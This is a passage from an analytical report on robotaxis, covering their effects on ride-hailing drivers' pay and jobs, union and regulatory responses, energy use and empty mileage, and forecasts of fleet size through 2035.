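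The best data on how robotaxis have affected drivers come from Gridwise, whose app tracks drivers' earnings. The Rideshare Guy reported that between July 2024 and July 2025, hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, and rose by 1.0% in markets without robotaxis. San Francisco had the largest drop.

Drivers in those four cities and Atlanta also completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Quartz. Gridwise Analytics (2026) says that trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast in robotaxi cities as elsewhere. That implies a drop of almost 3% elsewhere, which leaves about 2.5 percentage points that robotaxis could explain.

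Newer figures look better for drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* finds that San Francisco drivers earned 16% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2024. The median fare there stayed at $16.95, but the fee that Uber or Lyft kept fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. The two companies may have given up part of their share to keep drivers while competing with Waymo.

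Fee rates fell in all five robotaxi cities and rose in the rest of the country, which supports that explanation. But they fell by 29% in Atlanta and by only 3% in Los Angeles, where Waymo has its second-largest fleet, so competition from robotaxis is probably not the only cause.

Higher quarterly earnings don't necessarily mean higher hourly pay. Drivers may have worked longer hours, or part-timers may have quit, which would raise the average. Gridwise says its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market.

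Some drivers describe much larger losses. Several in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen by 30% to 40% in a year (*New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*). Waymo had only about 100 cars there at the time, which could have provided about 2,400 rides a day at 24 rides each. That would be a third of the city's ride-hailing trips only if the total were about 7,000 a day, which is implausibly few for a city of about a million people. Drivers who worked mainly in Waymo's operating area would have lost more than the average, but Waymo is unlikely to explain most of a loss that large.

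### The effect of more human drivers

As the number of drivers grows, each one also gets fewer trips. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) shows that taxi and limousine services gained nearly 122,000 self-employed people between 2022 and 2023. That is about four to eight times as many drivers as 8,000 robotaxis could replace. Employment in the industry grew another 11% in 2024, according to an index in FRED's *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing* (2025).

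The industry grew even faster after Uber arrived. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* shows that the number of self-employed drivers rose from 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.2 million in 2019. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) uses tax data to show that ride-hailing apps greatly increased the rate at which people entered the industry.

Because it is easy to start driving for an app, people keep joining as long as it pays better than their alternatives. It is also easy to stop, so robotaxis will probably cause few formal layoffs at first. Instead, drivers will get fewer trips, and some will quit.

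Guangdong is a useful comparison because robotaxis operate in only part of the province. In the first half of 2025, taxis in the Pearl River Delta, which includes Guangzhou and Shenzhen, made 15.5% fewer trips a day than in the previous six months. In eastern Guangdong, which has no known robotaxi service, taxis made 17.0% fewer. The province also gained 32,200 licensed ride-hailing cars in those six months, about four times the number of robotaxis worldwide.

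Shantou, in eastern Guangdong, had 8,712 licensed ride-hailing cars in June 2026, up from 5,400 a year earlier, according to the city's government. Average daily orders per car fell from 14.6 to 13.6, and average daily revenue per car fell from 244 yuan to 236. The 7% drop in orders per car is larger than the drop in trips per hour in the American robotaxi cities, although the two measures aren't quite the same. Lu (2026) reported in *China ride-sharing drivers compete for passengers, offer karaoke, haircuts* that competition among Chinese drivers has become so intense that some offer passengers karaoke, haircuts or massages.

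### Wuhan before and after the shutdown

Wuhan had about 24,000 cab drivers in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and Baidu planned to have 1,000 robotaxis there by the end of that year. On the assumptions above, 1,000 cars could do the work of 2,000 to 4,000 drivers, or 8% to 16% of the city's cab drivers. But robotaxis also take trips from ride-hailing drivers, so the loss to each group would be smaller.

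In Reuters' *China’s drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace*, Liu Yi, a ride-hailing driver in Wuhan, predicted that "everyone will go hungry". Liu had started driving part-time that year because construction work had slowed. The property slump was pushing people into driving just as Baidu was adding robotaxis, so either the new drivers or the robotaxis could have caused incomes in Wuhan to fall.

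IANS's *AI Job Losses in China* (2026) says that robotaxis left taxi drivers in Wuhan without work, but it doesn't say how many. Baidu's shutdown in April 2026 was an unusually good test of the effect on drivers, because almost all the robotaxis left the streets at once while the human drivers stayed. If the robotaxis had been taking many of their trips, the drivers' earnings should have risen within weeks. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of earnings before and after the shutdown, though Didi and the city government probably have the data.

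### What jobs do robotaxis create?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time, and keeping that many on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time employees. The company told a Senate hearing that month that some of these staff work in the Philippines, so not all of the jobs are open to the American drivers the cars might replace.

Depot jobs, such as cleaning and charging, have to be near the cars. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a Waymo depot worker who often has to remove human faeces from the cars. An Uber driver usually has to clean up after passengers too, but a depot worker cleans one car after another.

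If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars needs an hour of depot work a day, that work amounts to about 700 full-time jobs. Remote assistance would add about 400 if it has grown with the fleet. Even if depots need three times as many hours, the total is about 2,500 jobs, compared with the 8,000 to 15,000 drivers whose work the cars could do. Mechanics, roadside staff and engineers add more, but probably not enough to make up the difference. A robotaxi can be much cheaper than an ordinary taxi only if it needs far less paid work per ride.

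There are few reliable pay figures for these jobs. Even for taxi drivers, the official American median of $36,220 a year excludes the self-employed, who make up nearly the whole occupation. So it is hard to know whether a driver who moved to a depot job would earn more or less, but they would work fixed shifts instead of choosing their hours.

In a 2024 Reuters story carried by Business Reporter, Baidu said its robotaxis complemented existing transport and would create jobs in monitoring, testing and data analysis. Some drivers could learn to monitor cars, but few could easily move into data analysis.

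Some driving jobs should last longer than others. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) quotes the researcher Leah Kaplan, who points out that people forget what drivers provide besides the ride. Passengers who need help with a wheelchair or heavy luggage still need a human driver, as does anyone who lives outside the area where robotaxis operate.

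### What unions, companies and governments want

Drivers' unions have had their clearest successes in places that don't yet have robotaxis. In spring 2026, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped its plan to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill after a meeting with labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 people (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). In October, unions rallied in Cambridge, next to Boston, and warned a city committee about the risks to safety and the local economy (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

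Drivers have a weaker position in Atlanta, where Waymo already operates. They rallied in July 2026 and circulated a petition for regulation, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). A month later their union said that Waymo was lowering their pay, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*.

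Uber dispatches the Waymos in Atlanta, so it decides whether a trip goes to a robotaxi or a human driver. UCLA Anderson Review describes research showing that adding robotaxis to a ride-hailing fleet can harm or benefit drivers, depending on how the company assigns rides. If Uber sent robotaxis mainly to customers who would otherwise face a long wait, drivers would lose few trips. Drivers could ask for a rule like that even where they have no chance of a ban on robotaxis.

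#### Uber's alliance with the unions

Uber now wants American lawmakers to require "hybrid networks", in which any company that offers robotaxi rides must also offer human drivers. In New Jersey its lobbyists proposed that people drive at least 85% of each operator's rides during a three-year pilot, according to Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*.

Under that rule, a company with 300 robotaxis that each give 24 rides a day would have to provide about 41,000 rides a day with human drivers. Waymo has no human drivers, so it would have to recruit thousands or work through a company like Uber. The proposal therefore protects Uber's business at least as much as drivers' jobs.

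Waymo says the rule is unnecessary because its cars already share cities with human-driven services. They do today, but that doesn't protect drivers if Waymo's share keeps growing. Capping robotaxis' share of all rides in a city would protect them without forcing Waymo to build a second business or give Uber a cut. The cap would also keep some passengers from using a service they prefer and that may be safer, so it makes most sense as a temporary measure.

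Uber may soon stop helping unions slow the rollout of robotaxis. It has put more than $10 billion into buying vehicles and taking stakes in self-driving companies, though robotaxis still provide less than 0.5% of its trips. Manny Pastreich, who leads the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, welcomes Uber's help but isn't relying on it to last.

#### Bans, partnerships and retraining

The strongest protection for drivers' jobs is still a law that requires a human driver, as in New York. Boston councillors have proposed requiring a safety operator in every car. That would keep one job per car, but the operator would probably be an employee of the robotaxi company, not an existing taxi driver.

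Shanghai chose a milder approach. It requires robotaxi companies to work with traditional taxi companies, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). This gives the taxi companies a part in the robotaxi business, but their drivers benefit only if the companies share the income or find them other work.

China's labour ministry has acknowledged that AI is visibly replacing some jobs, according to SCMP. IANS mentions hiring quotas as a possible response but warns that protection may come too late for people now losing work.

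No American state or Chinese city appears to have passed a levy on robotaxis to pay for drivers' retraining. A 50-cent charge on each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would raise about $13 million a year. Split among 8,000 to 15,000 drivers, that would be roughly $850 to $1,600 each, which might cover a short course but is far too little to replace lost income.

### Migrant drivers in the Gulf

The vast majority of taxi drivers in the United Arab Emirates are Asian migrants, according to *UAE launch trials of autonomous taxis*, a 2021 AFP story published by Trends. These drivers can't form unions. Their right to live in the country usually depends on having a job, so drivers who lose theirs may have to leave.

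All the robotaxi trips in Dubai on an average day in August 2026 would have filled fewer than four drivers' shifts. At that scale, Semafor's claim that the start of commercial service in Abu Dhabi marked "the beginning of the end" for taxi drivers is premature, at least for Dubai. Abu Dhabi's 300 to 500 WeRide cars could replace 600 to 1,900 drivers if all of them were in full service.

In 2021 Dubai was aiming for 4,000 self-driving taxis by 2030, enough to do the work of 8,000 to 15,000 drivers. Taxi companies could make much of that reduction by recruiting fewer drivers abroad as existing contracts end. Few drivers in Dubai would then be laid off, and much of the loss would fall on people in South Asia who would otherwise have been hired.

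## What do robotaxis do to energy use and traffic?

Robotaxis still use very little energy. The 8,000 cars in the IEA's count would need about as much electricity in a year as 20,000 American homes. Their effect on traffic could matter sooner in the few cities where they are common, because a robotaxi drives almost as far empty as it does with passengers. Whether emissions rise or fall depends mostly on how passengers would otherwise have travelled.

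### Why the IEA follows self-driving cars

Road vehicles account for nearly half of global oil use, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026), so the agency tracks developments that might change what people drive. It argues that automation and electric drive reinforce each other. The IEA (2026) noted in slides for the launch of its yearly report that electric cars sold in 2025 were about twice as likely as other cars to have partial automation.

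That correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other, because about 70% of the world's electric vehicles are in China, where carmakers often include advanced driver assistance even in base models. Robotaxis are a better test, because their developers choose a car specifically for self-driving. The IEA gives four reasons they choose electric cars.

Electricity is usually cheaper than petrol per mile, so an electric taxi saves more the farther it drives. The saving shrinks if the company has to pay public fast-charging prices.

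A second reason to make robotaxis electric is that software can control an electric car more easily, since the car has fewer mechanical parts and often a central computer. This is more a convenience than a requirement. Waymo used hybrid Chrysler vans for years, and its ride-hailing fleet became fully electric only in April 2023, according to Waymo's *Paving the way toward a fully electric ride-hailing fleet* (2023).

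City emission rules are the third reason, though they matter much more in some places than others, and no such rule required Waymo to go electric. A 2021 California law requires new self-driving cars to be zero-emission from model year 2031, as far as federal law allows.

The last reason is that sensors and computers need a steady supply of power, from several hundred watts to over 1 kW. A large battery can provide this for hours while the car is parked. A hybrid's high-voltage battery is small, so its engine would have to start now and then to keep the computers on.

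The drawback of a battery is the time it takes to charge. In *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao (2026) calculate that a Jaguar I-Pace driving continuously at 30 to 40 mph would use up its 250-mile (400 km) range in about six hours, and that a depot visit can take around an hour. They conclude that cars may need several visits a day. Waymo's cars average only about 140 miles (220 km) a day, though, so one or two charges should usually be enough.

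### Are all robotaxis really battery-electric?

The IEA says so without qualification, but there have been exceptions. In September 2025 Lyft began offering rides in Atlanta in hybrid Toyota Siennas from the developer May Mobility, according to Lyft's *A New Chapter for Rideshare* (2025). Reuters' *Lyft, May Mobility roll out robotaxi service in Atlanta* (2025) reported that fares were comparable to regular fares. The cars had safety operators at launch, so the service did not meet the IEA's definition of commercial. May Mobility planned to offer rides in the same hybrid model on Uber in Arlington, Texas, by the end of 2025, according to the City of Arlington's *Uber, May Mobility Team Up to Launch Autonomous Vehicles in Arlington*.

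Pony.ai is a more awkward case for the IEA because its older robotaxis have combustion engines. Gasgoo's *Exceeding its annual target, Pony.ai's Robotaxi fleet reaches 1159 vehicles* reports that 667 of the company's 961 robotaxis were seventh-generation cars on 30 September 2025, which leaves 294 older ones. SelfDrivingCars360 identifies the two previous generations as the Lexus RX450h and the Toyota Sienna. The seventh generation began driverless paid service only in November, so the older cars probably provided many of Pony.ai's paid rides earlier that year.

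Even if the IEA's total included all 294, they would be less than 4% of it. "Nearly all" would have been accurate, and the exceptions should become rarer. Waymo will start testing the battery-electric Toyota bZ4X in Japan in 2027 (Waymo, 2026). May Mobility is also switching to electric vehicles, with a plan for 10,000 electric Volkswagen vans over five years. The vans could reach ride-hailing companies from 2028, according to Stumpf's *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi*.

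### How much electricity do 8,000 cars use?

A robotaxi uses electricity to drive and to run its computers and sensors. Suppose that each car drives 300 km a day at 0.18 kWh per km, and that its electronics draw 1 kW for 16 hours a day. Over a year, the fleet uses:

driving: 8,000 × 300 × 0.18 × 365 ≈ 158 million kWh, or 158 GWh

electronics: 8,000 × 1 × 16 × 365 ≈ 47 million kWh, or 47 GWh

The total is about 204 GWh, enough to supply about 19,500 average American homes for a year at roughly 10,500 kWh each. It is less than 0.1% of the 250 TWh (250,000 GWh) that the world's electric vehicles used in 2025, according to the IEA's *Outlook for electric mobility* (2026).

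The figure for distance driven is probably too high. At Waymo's average of 220 km a day, the energy total would be 116 GWh, and Baidu's cars seem to drive less than Waymo's. The figure for consumption per kilometre is more reliable, since *From Smarter to Hungrier* (2026), a paper on the energy use of car software, puts ordinary electric cars at about 15 to 20 kWh per 100 km.

Estimates for the electronics vary much more. *From Smarter to Hungrier* cites 800 to 1,000 watts for robotaxi-level computing, against 70 to 150 watts for the computers in Teslas that people drive themselves. *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025), a simulation of a 300-car fleet, assumes that computing and sensing take half the battery. In the example above, the electronics would have to draw about 3.4 kW to use as much as the driving does. That is more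 than three times the other estimates, so the assumption is probably out of date or deliberately cautious. If it were right, the worldwide fleet would use about 315 GWh.

With the original assumptions, the roughly 13,000 robotaxis of autumn 2026 would use about 330 GWh a year. A million would use 25.6 TWh, which is about a tenth of what all electric vehicles used in 2025 but less than 2% of the 1,500 TWh that the IEA expects them to use in 2035 under current policies. A million robotaxis would therefore be a small part of the world's electricity demand, but charging hundreds of them at one depot in the early evening could strain a local grid.

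### Empty mileage in California

The best data on empty driving come from Waymo's reports to California. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars had a passenger for about 54% of the distance. The paper counted all other driving as empty, whether a car was waiting for a request, moving to a busier area or on its way to a pick-up.

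Cars drove empty much more at the start, when they had a passenger for just 36% of their miles. By the end of 2025, the empty distance per trip had fallen from 5.1 miles to 2.8 as the fleet grew. But the improvement levelled off in mid-2025, with 43% to 45% of all miles still empty. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* found that 44.3% of miles were empty in September 2025, many of them driven while waiting for a trip.

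Since then the trend has reversed, and 47.9% of Waymo's California miles were empty in the third quarter of 2026. A car now drives about 1.92 miles in total for every mile with a passenger. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* gives a June figure of 3.9 miles for the average ride. If that average still held, the empty distance per trip was back up to about 3.6 miles.

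It is less clear whether robotaxis drive empty more than Ubers do. Abdelhalim cites research in which ordinary ride-hailing cars drove empty for more than 40% of their mileage. *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, by the advocacy group Open Plans, puts New York's ride-hailing cars at 1.49 miles driven per passenger mile, or 33% empty, and Waymo in California at 1.71. Robotaxis would therefore drive about 15% further for the same rides, or 29% further with the newer Waymo figure of 1.92. But New York is unusually dense, so a Waymo there might also find its next passenger closer by than in California.

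Companies can reduce some of this driving by planning charging better. In the model by Afèche and colleagues, each part of a city has a battery level below which a car should return to the depot instead of moving to another area for customers. A car near the depot may top up early, while one with a low battery shouldn't cross the city to a busy district only to turn back. In a simulation based on New York taxi trips, taking the battery into account raised profit by at least 10.5%. The model aims to maximise profit, not reduce traffic, but the two goals partly overlap because empty trips cost money.

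### What would passengers have done instead?

For each mile a passenger rides, the change in traffic is

T = 1 ÷ (s(1 − e)) − p − hu

where e is the share of miles the robotaxi drives empty and s the average number of separate bookings on board when it is occupied. The share of passenger miles that people would otherwise have driven in their own cars is p, the share they would have travelled by Uber or similar is u, and h is the distance such a car drives per passenger mile. The formula ignores detours for shared rides.

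The table uses Waymo's 47.9% empty miles, New York's h of 1.49 and no sharing. For emissions, it assumes the electricity use from the earlier example, the average American power mix (about 370 g of CO₂ per kWh) and a typical American petrol car (about 250 g per km). It leaves out charging losses, oil refining and the manufacture of the cars.

| What the robotaxi ride replaces | Change in traffic per passenger km | Change in CO₂ per passenger km |
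|---|---|---|
| Uber or Lyft in a petrol car | +0.43 km | −205 g |
| Driving one's own petrol car | +0.92 km | −85 g |
| Driving one's own electric car | +0.92 km | +100 g |
| Walking, a bus that runs anyway, or no trip | +1.92 km | +165 g |

Traffic increases in every row. A robotaxi that never drove empty would generate as much traffic as a private car, so replacing car trips one for one can't reduce traffic unless passengers share. At today's empty mileage, robotaxis would have to carry nearly two separate bookings at a time, on average, to match private cars.

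Waymo's trips in California have averaged about 1.4 passengers. This is weak evidence of how many strangers would share a car for a lower fare, because most trips with more than one passenger were probably friends or families travelling together, though Abdelhalim takes the figure as a sign that people are reluctant to share. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) simulated automated shuttles in two parts of Atlanta and found that some ways of running them reduced both the total distance driven and the distance driven empty. However, a simulation can assume that people will accept detours that a company would have to persuade them to take.

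Emissions fall only if enough rides replace petrol cars. If robotaxis took passengers from petrol Ubers and from the options in the last row, emissions would fall as long as those options made up less than about 55% of the distance. If the petrol cars were private cars instead of Ubers, the limit would be about 34%.

Studies of human-driven ride-hailing suggest that those limits leave little margin. 48 Hills (2024) describes a University of California, Davis, study that tracked the trips of 9,600 people in California's largest urban areas. More than half of their Uber and Lyft rides replaced walking, cycling, carpooling or public transport, or were trips they would not otherwise have made. No comparable survey of robotaxi passengers seems to exist. Many of them would probably have taken an Uber otherwise, and replacing an Uber ride is the best case for both traffic and emissions.

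*Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* found more demand in walkable districts with many jobs and a mix of homes and businesses. *Substitution or Complement?* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of ordinary ride-hailing trips that could replace public transport fell sharply beyond about 0.7 km from a bus hub. Robotaxis are therefore popular in the kind of place where a bus is often an alternative, which hints that they replace some bus trips. But such places produce many trips of every kind, so this doesn't prove that the passengers would otherwise have taken a bus.

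Waymo says robotaxis will persuade people to give up their own cars and will take them to and from public transport. Streetsblog USA (2026) quotes a company representative saying Waymo wants to be "an alternative for personal car usage". This could reduce traffic in the long run, because someone who pays for each ride has a reason to make fewer trips than someone who owns a car. Uber and Lyft made the same promise, but Streetsblog USA reports that driving in New York increased after they arrived. Mass Transit reports that San Francisco's transportation authority blamed ride-hailing for two-thirds of an earlier increase in the city's traffic.

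At a typical fare of $17, few people can replace a car with Waymo. The IEA doesn't expect robotaxis to have much effect outside ride-hailing before 2035, so their effect on car ownership is unlikely to offset their empty miles soon.

Waymo's cars drive roughly 380,000 miles a day in California, only about 0.04% of the state's traffic. Their effect on congestion depends on where and when they drive. An empty car in central San Francisco at 5 p.m. delays far more people than one in a suburb at 3 a.m. The mileage data Abdelhalim used are monthly statewide totals, so they can't separate the two.

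### Kerbs, depots and blocked streets

In California, Waymo's cars wait about 18 minutes between trips and spend an estimated 58% of that time parked. Parking takes up kerb space but saves energy. A parked car drawing 1 kW uses 0.3 kWh in 18 minutes, while one circling at 20 km/h uses more than four times as much.

Open Plans estimates that empty mileage rises by 1.5% for each percentage point drop in parked time. If Waymo's cars could park for only 33% of their waiting time, as might happen in New York, they would drive 37% more miles without passengers. Streetsblog NYC (2026), which shares a parent company with Open Plans, reported that less parking could add roughly 62,000 vehicle miles a day in the city and called the increase "not massive".

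Fleet size also matters, because a company with enough robotaxis for Friday night has more than it needs on Tuesday morning. Truslow and Higgins (2026), in *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits*, therefore favour hybrid networks, in which human drivers cover the peaks. Lyft funded their work and would benefit from such networks, but idle cars are a real problem.

Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* suggests fees, more pick-up zones and possible limits on robotaxis in dense areas with good public transport. A charge on miles driven without passengers at busy times would address the problem most directly, especially if it also applied to Uber. The charge would require more detailed data than California publishes, and a city would have to offer waiting areas so that companies could park empty cars instead of driving them around.

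Depots can shift traffic and noise from one neighbourhood to another. Waymo has charged, cleaned and repaired most of its San Francisco cars at one site in the south-east of the city, which means many cars have to cross town to reach it. More depots would shorten those trips but bring noise closer to homes. In 2025, Santa Monica ordered Waymo to stop overnight work at two charging sites after neighbours complained, and the company sued the city.

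Transit agencies have also started to object. San Diego's transit board filed a protest with the state to slow Waymo's arrival there, according to The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026).

A stopped robotaxi can hold up a bus or a fire engine, as the San Francisco power cut showed, but it adds no miles to the traffic figures. Waymo gave California's regulator data on stopped cars in a 2026 filing that apparently concerned the power cut, but it reserved the right to keep such data confidential in its regular reports. Without regular figures, a city can't tell how often stopped robotaxis obstruct its emergency crews beyond a few notorious cases.

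## How large could the fleet be by 2035?

Most forecasts imply about 1 million to 1.5 million robotaxis by 2035, roughly 100 times as many as now. To get there, the fleet would have to grow by about two-thirds a year for a decade. That is close to its pace in 2026, but that rate is much harder to sustain once a fleet is large. Most past predictions about self-driving cars were also far too high.

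### Where the forecasts come from

The IEA wrote in May 2026 that estimates for 2035 ranged from 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis, concentrated in 40 to 80 cities. The fleet range is the one Hagenmaier and colleagues published for BCG in January. The number of cities comes from *Autonomous Vehicles: Timeline and Roadmap Ahead* (2025), a white paper that the World Economic Forum wrote with BCG. The IEA's figures are therefore not independent of BCG's.

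The 40 to 80 cities are only those with large fleets, of which there were six in 2024, three in the United States and three in China. Dividing the low end of BCG's fleet range by 40 cities and the high end by 80 gives 17,500 to 37,500 cars per city. San Francisco, Waymo's largest market, had a little over 1,200 Waymos in September 2026.

In its base scenario, BCG expects 850,000 robotaxis in China, 350,000 in the United States and 120,000 in Europe, or 1.32 million in total. In its optimistic scenario, it expects three million. The regional figures in AFP's June story do not add up to three million, probably because AFP took them from one scenario and the total from the other.

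Berg Insight forecasts 1.53 million robotaxis by 2036, Malinga reported in October 2026. At a steady growth rate, that would mean about 930,000 in 2035. Berg Insight also expects $158.7 billion in fares in 2036, or about $284 per car per day. That is hard to reconcile with BCG's view that fares will fall to around 80 cents per kilometre. At that price, a car would need 355 km of paid rides a day to earn $284. Waymo's average car now drives about 220 km a day, and in California nearly half the distance is driven without passengers. Berg Insight must expect higher fares, much busier cars or both.

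S&P Global Mobility expects yearly sales of Level 4 vehicles for passenger services to rise from fewer than 10,000 in 2025 to roughly 500,000 in 2035. If sales grow at a steady rate and each car lasts five years, the fleet in 2035 would be about 1.3 million, almost exactly BCG's base scenario.

| Forecast | Published | Fleet | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, low | January 2026 | 700,000 in 2035 | 56% |
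| BCG, base | January 2026 | 1.32 million in 2035 | 67% |
| BCG, optimistic | January 2026 | 3 million in 2035 | 81% |
| S&P Global Mobility | April 2026 | about 1.3 million in 2035, estimated from sales | 66% |
| Berg Insight | October 2026 | 1.53 million in 2036 | 64% |

The growth rates start from the IEA's count of 8,000 cars at the end of 2025, except Berg Insight's, which starts from its own count of 6,500.

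In separate forecasts made in 2025, Goldman Sachs projected about 35,000 robotaxis in the United States and 500,000 in China in 2030. The US figure already looks low, since Waymo alone reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. The forecast for China looks far too high, because the country has perhaps 7,500 robotaxis now and its fleet would have to nearly triple every year for four years.

### How fast would the fleet have to grow?

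To go from 8,000 cars to a fleet of F in ten years, average yearly growth g has to be

g = (F ÷ 8,000)^(1/10) − 1

With F at 700,000, g is 56%. With F at 3 million, it is 81%.

The fleet more than doubled in 2025, so all these forecasts assume slower growth. Growth has slowed in 2026. If companies keep adding cars at their recent pace, the fleet will end the year at around 14,000, up 75%. The number of driverless cars in regular paid service has grown less, from about 7,000 to 10,000 by autumn. China's freeze on permits and the shutdown in Wuhan explain part of the slowdown, but Waymo's growth has slowed too. Its fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in February to 4,000 in October, a rate of 54% a year. Pony.ai more than doubled its fleet over roughly the same period.

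Growth at a steady percentage would also require adding far more cars in the last years than in the first. At 81% a year, companies would have to add 1.3 million robotaxis in 2035 alone, well over twice the sales that S&P Global Mobility expects.

Growth will more likely be fast at first and then slow down. If the fleet doubled every year from 14,000 at the end of 2026, it would reach 224,000 by the end of 2030. It would then have to grow 26% a year to reach 700,000 by the end of 2035, or 68% a year to reach 3 million. It should therefore be fairly clear by the end of 2030 whether the top of BCG's range is possible.

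### Are the companies meeting their targets?

| Company | Target | Deadline | Latest figure | On course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | 3,000 or more | end of 2026 | 2,768 on 30 September | yes |
| Waymo | 8,000 | end of 2026 | 4,000–4,500 in October | almost certainly not |
| Waymo | 20,000 | end of 2027 | 4,000–4,500 in October | unlikely |
| Uber | 100,000 | none | at least 30,000 ordered in two deals | too early to tell |

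Pony.ai was adding nearly 300 cars a month, so it has probably passed 3,000 already.

Waymo's targets are not official. DiMauro reported them for Semafor, citing people familiar with the plans, and Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026). To reach 8,000 by New Year, Waymo would have had to double its fleet in ten weeks. The recalls in November covered at most 4,488 cars. Waymo might get closer to 8,000 by counting cars that have left the factory but can't carry passengers yet.

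To reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, Waymo would need to add about 1,100 a month, roughly nine times its average since February. Money shouldn't be the obstacle, because 16,000 more cars at $70,000 each would cost $1.1 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion Waymo borrowed in October from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone.

Finding passengers could be harder. At 20 rides per car per day, 20,000 cars would provide 2.8 million rides a week, over five times Waymo's current total of roughly half a million. Waymo's rides in California fell slightly in the third quarter even though its cars drove further. Much of the growth would therefore have to come from new places. Herger lists about a dozen more American cities in preparation and ten countries abroad.

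BCG estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars, probably in 10 to 15 cities, for its operations to break even. Waymo is already in enough cities, so it has good reason to add cars quickly.

Uber's target of 100,000 autonomous vehicles, about seven times the present world fleet, is often misquoted. S&P Global Mobility writes that Uber intends to reach it "by 2027". But when Uber and the chipmaker Nvidia announced the plan in October 2025, they said the expansion would start in 2027 and gave no date for reaching 100,000.

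Uber's two largest deals in early 2026 were for at least 20,000 cars from the American carmaker Lucid and 10,000 from Rivian. The Rivian order could grow to 40,000, but only if Rivian's self-driving technology meets certain targets. Uber also wanted robotaxis in at least 15 cities by the end of 2026. By early December it had them in at least ten, including some where the cars still carry a safety operator.

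### Why earlier forecasts failed

In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year, because Musk was counting customers' cars, whose software still needed human supervision. In July 2025 he predicted that Tesla's service would probably reach half the American population by the end of that year, but it reached only parts of Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

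Like Tesla, Waymo and Baidu have expanded more slowly than they said they would. In 2018 Waymo announced that up to 20,000 Jaguars would join its fleet in the first two years of production. Seven years later it had about 1,500 cars in total, and its reported target for 2027 is now 20,000. Baidu said in 2021 that Apollo Go would be in 65 cities by 2025, but it claims 30 today.

Consultants were optimistic too. Stricker, Herger and Guille (2018), of Bain, wrote that the move to robot taxis was "just around the corner" and that cities would begin to transform their transit systems within five years. By 2023, people could get a driverless taxi in only a handful of cities.

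The main mistake was to treat a good demonstration as nearly a finished product. The failures that make a car too dangerous to run without a driver are rare, so each one takes time to find and fix. After crashes, some companies, such as Uber and Cruise, lost their permits or their investors' patience. Companies also had a reason to promise early dates, since they were raising money or trying to sell cars.

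Today's forecasts have a better basis, because Waymo and the Chinese companies already run driverless services that people pay for. The uncertainty is now more about how quickly these services can spread, which still leaves plenty of room for error. BCG is also not a disinterested forecaster, because it advises companies in this industry.

### What limits growth now?

#### Cars and depots

The world's carmakers could easily build enough vehicles. Even sales of 500,000 robotaxis a year would be less than 1% of all light-vehicle sales, according to S&P Global Mobility. Hyundai plans to make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, Stumpf reports, and the Zeekr-built Ojai has begun service in three cities. American rules can still leave individual companies short of vehicles, Zoox because of the exemption cap and Waymo because of tariffs.

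BCG says that setting up a depot with charging, parking and staff takes up to two years in an American city and 18 months in a Chinese one. Once service starts, an operator typically adds only 250 to 300 cars a year. At 300 a year, one operator would have 3,000 cars in a city after a decade. Even with three operators in each of 80 cities, all starting now, the total would be 720,000. BCG's base scenario therefore requires companies to expand much faster than BCG says they do now.

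#### Permission from cities

Getting approval to run without a safety operator can take about two years, though it is usually quicker in China than in Europe or North America. Mapping, testing and launching take six to 18 months, and companies can do some of this while they wait for approval.

BCG gives inconsistent estimates of how long a robotaxi service takes to expand after it starts in a city. In its summary, BCG estimates that covering the whole service area takes four to six years at current rates, but later it estimates six to ten years to cover 80% of the area. If the slower estimate is right, a service that starts in 2030 will still be expanding in 2036, so most of the cars in a 2035 forecast would have to be in cities where service starts in the next few years.

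Few of those cities are likely to be in Europe, where the World Economic Forum expects mainly small, controlled pilots until at least 2030.

#### Weather

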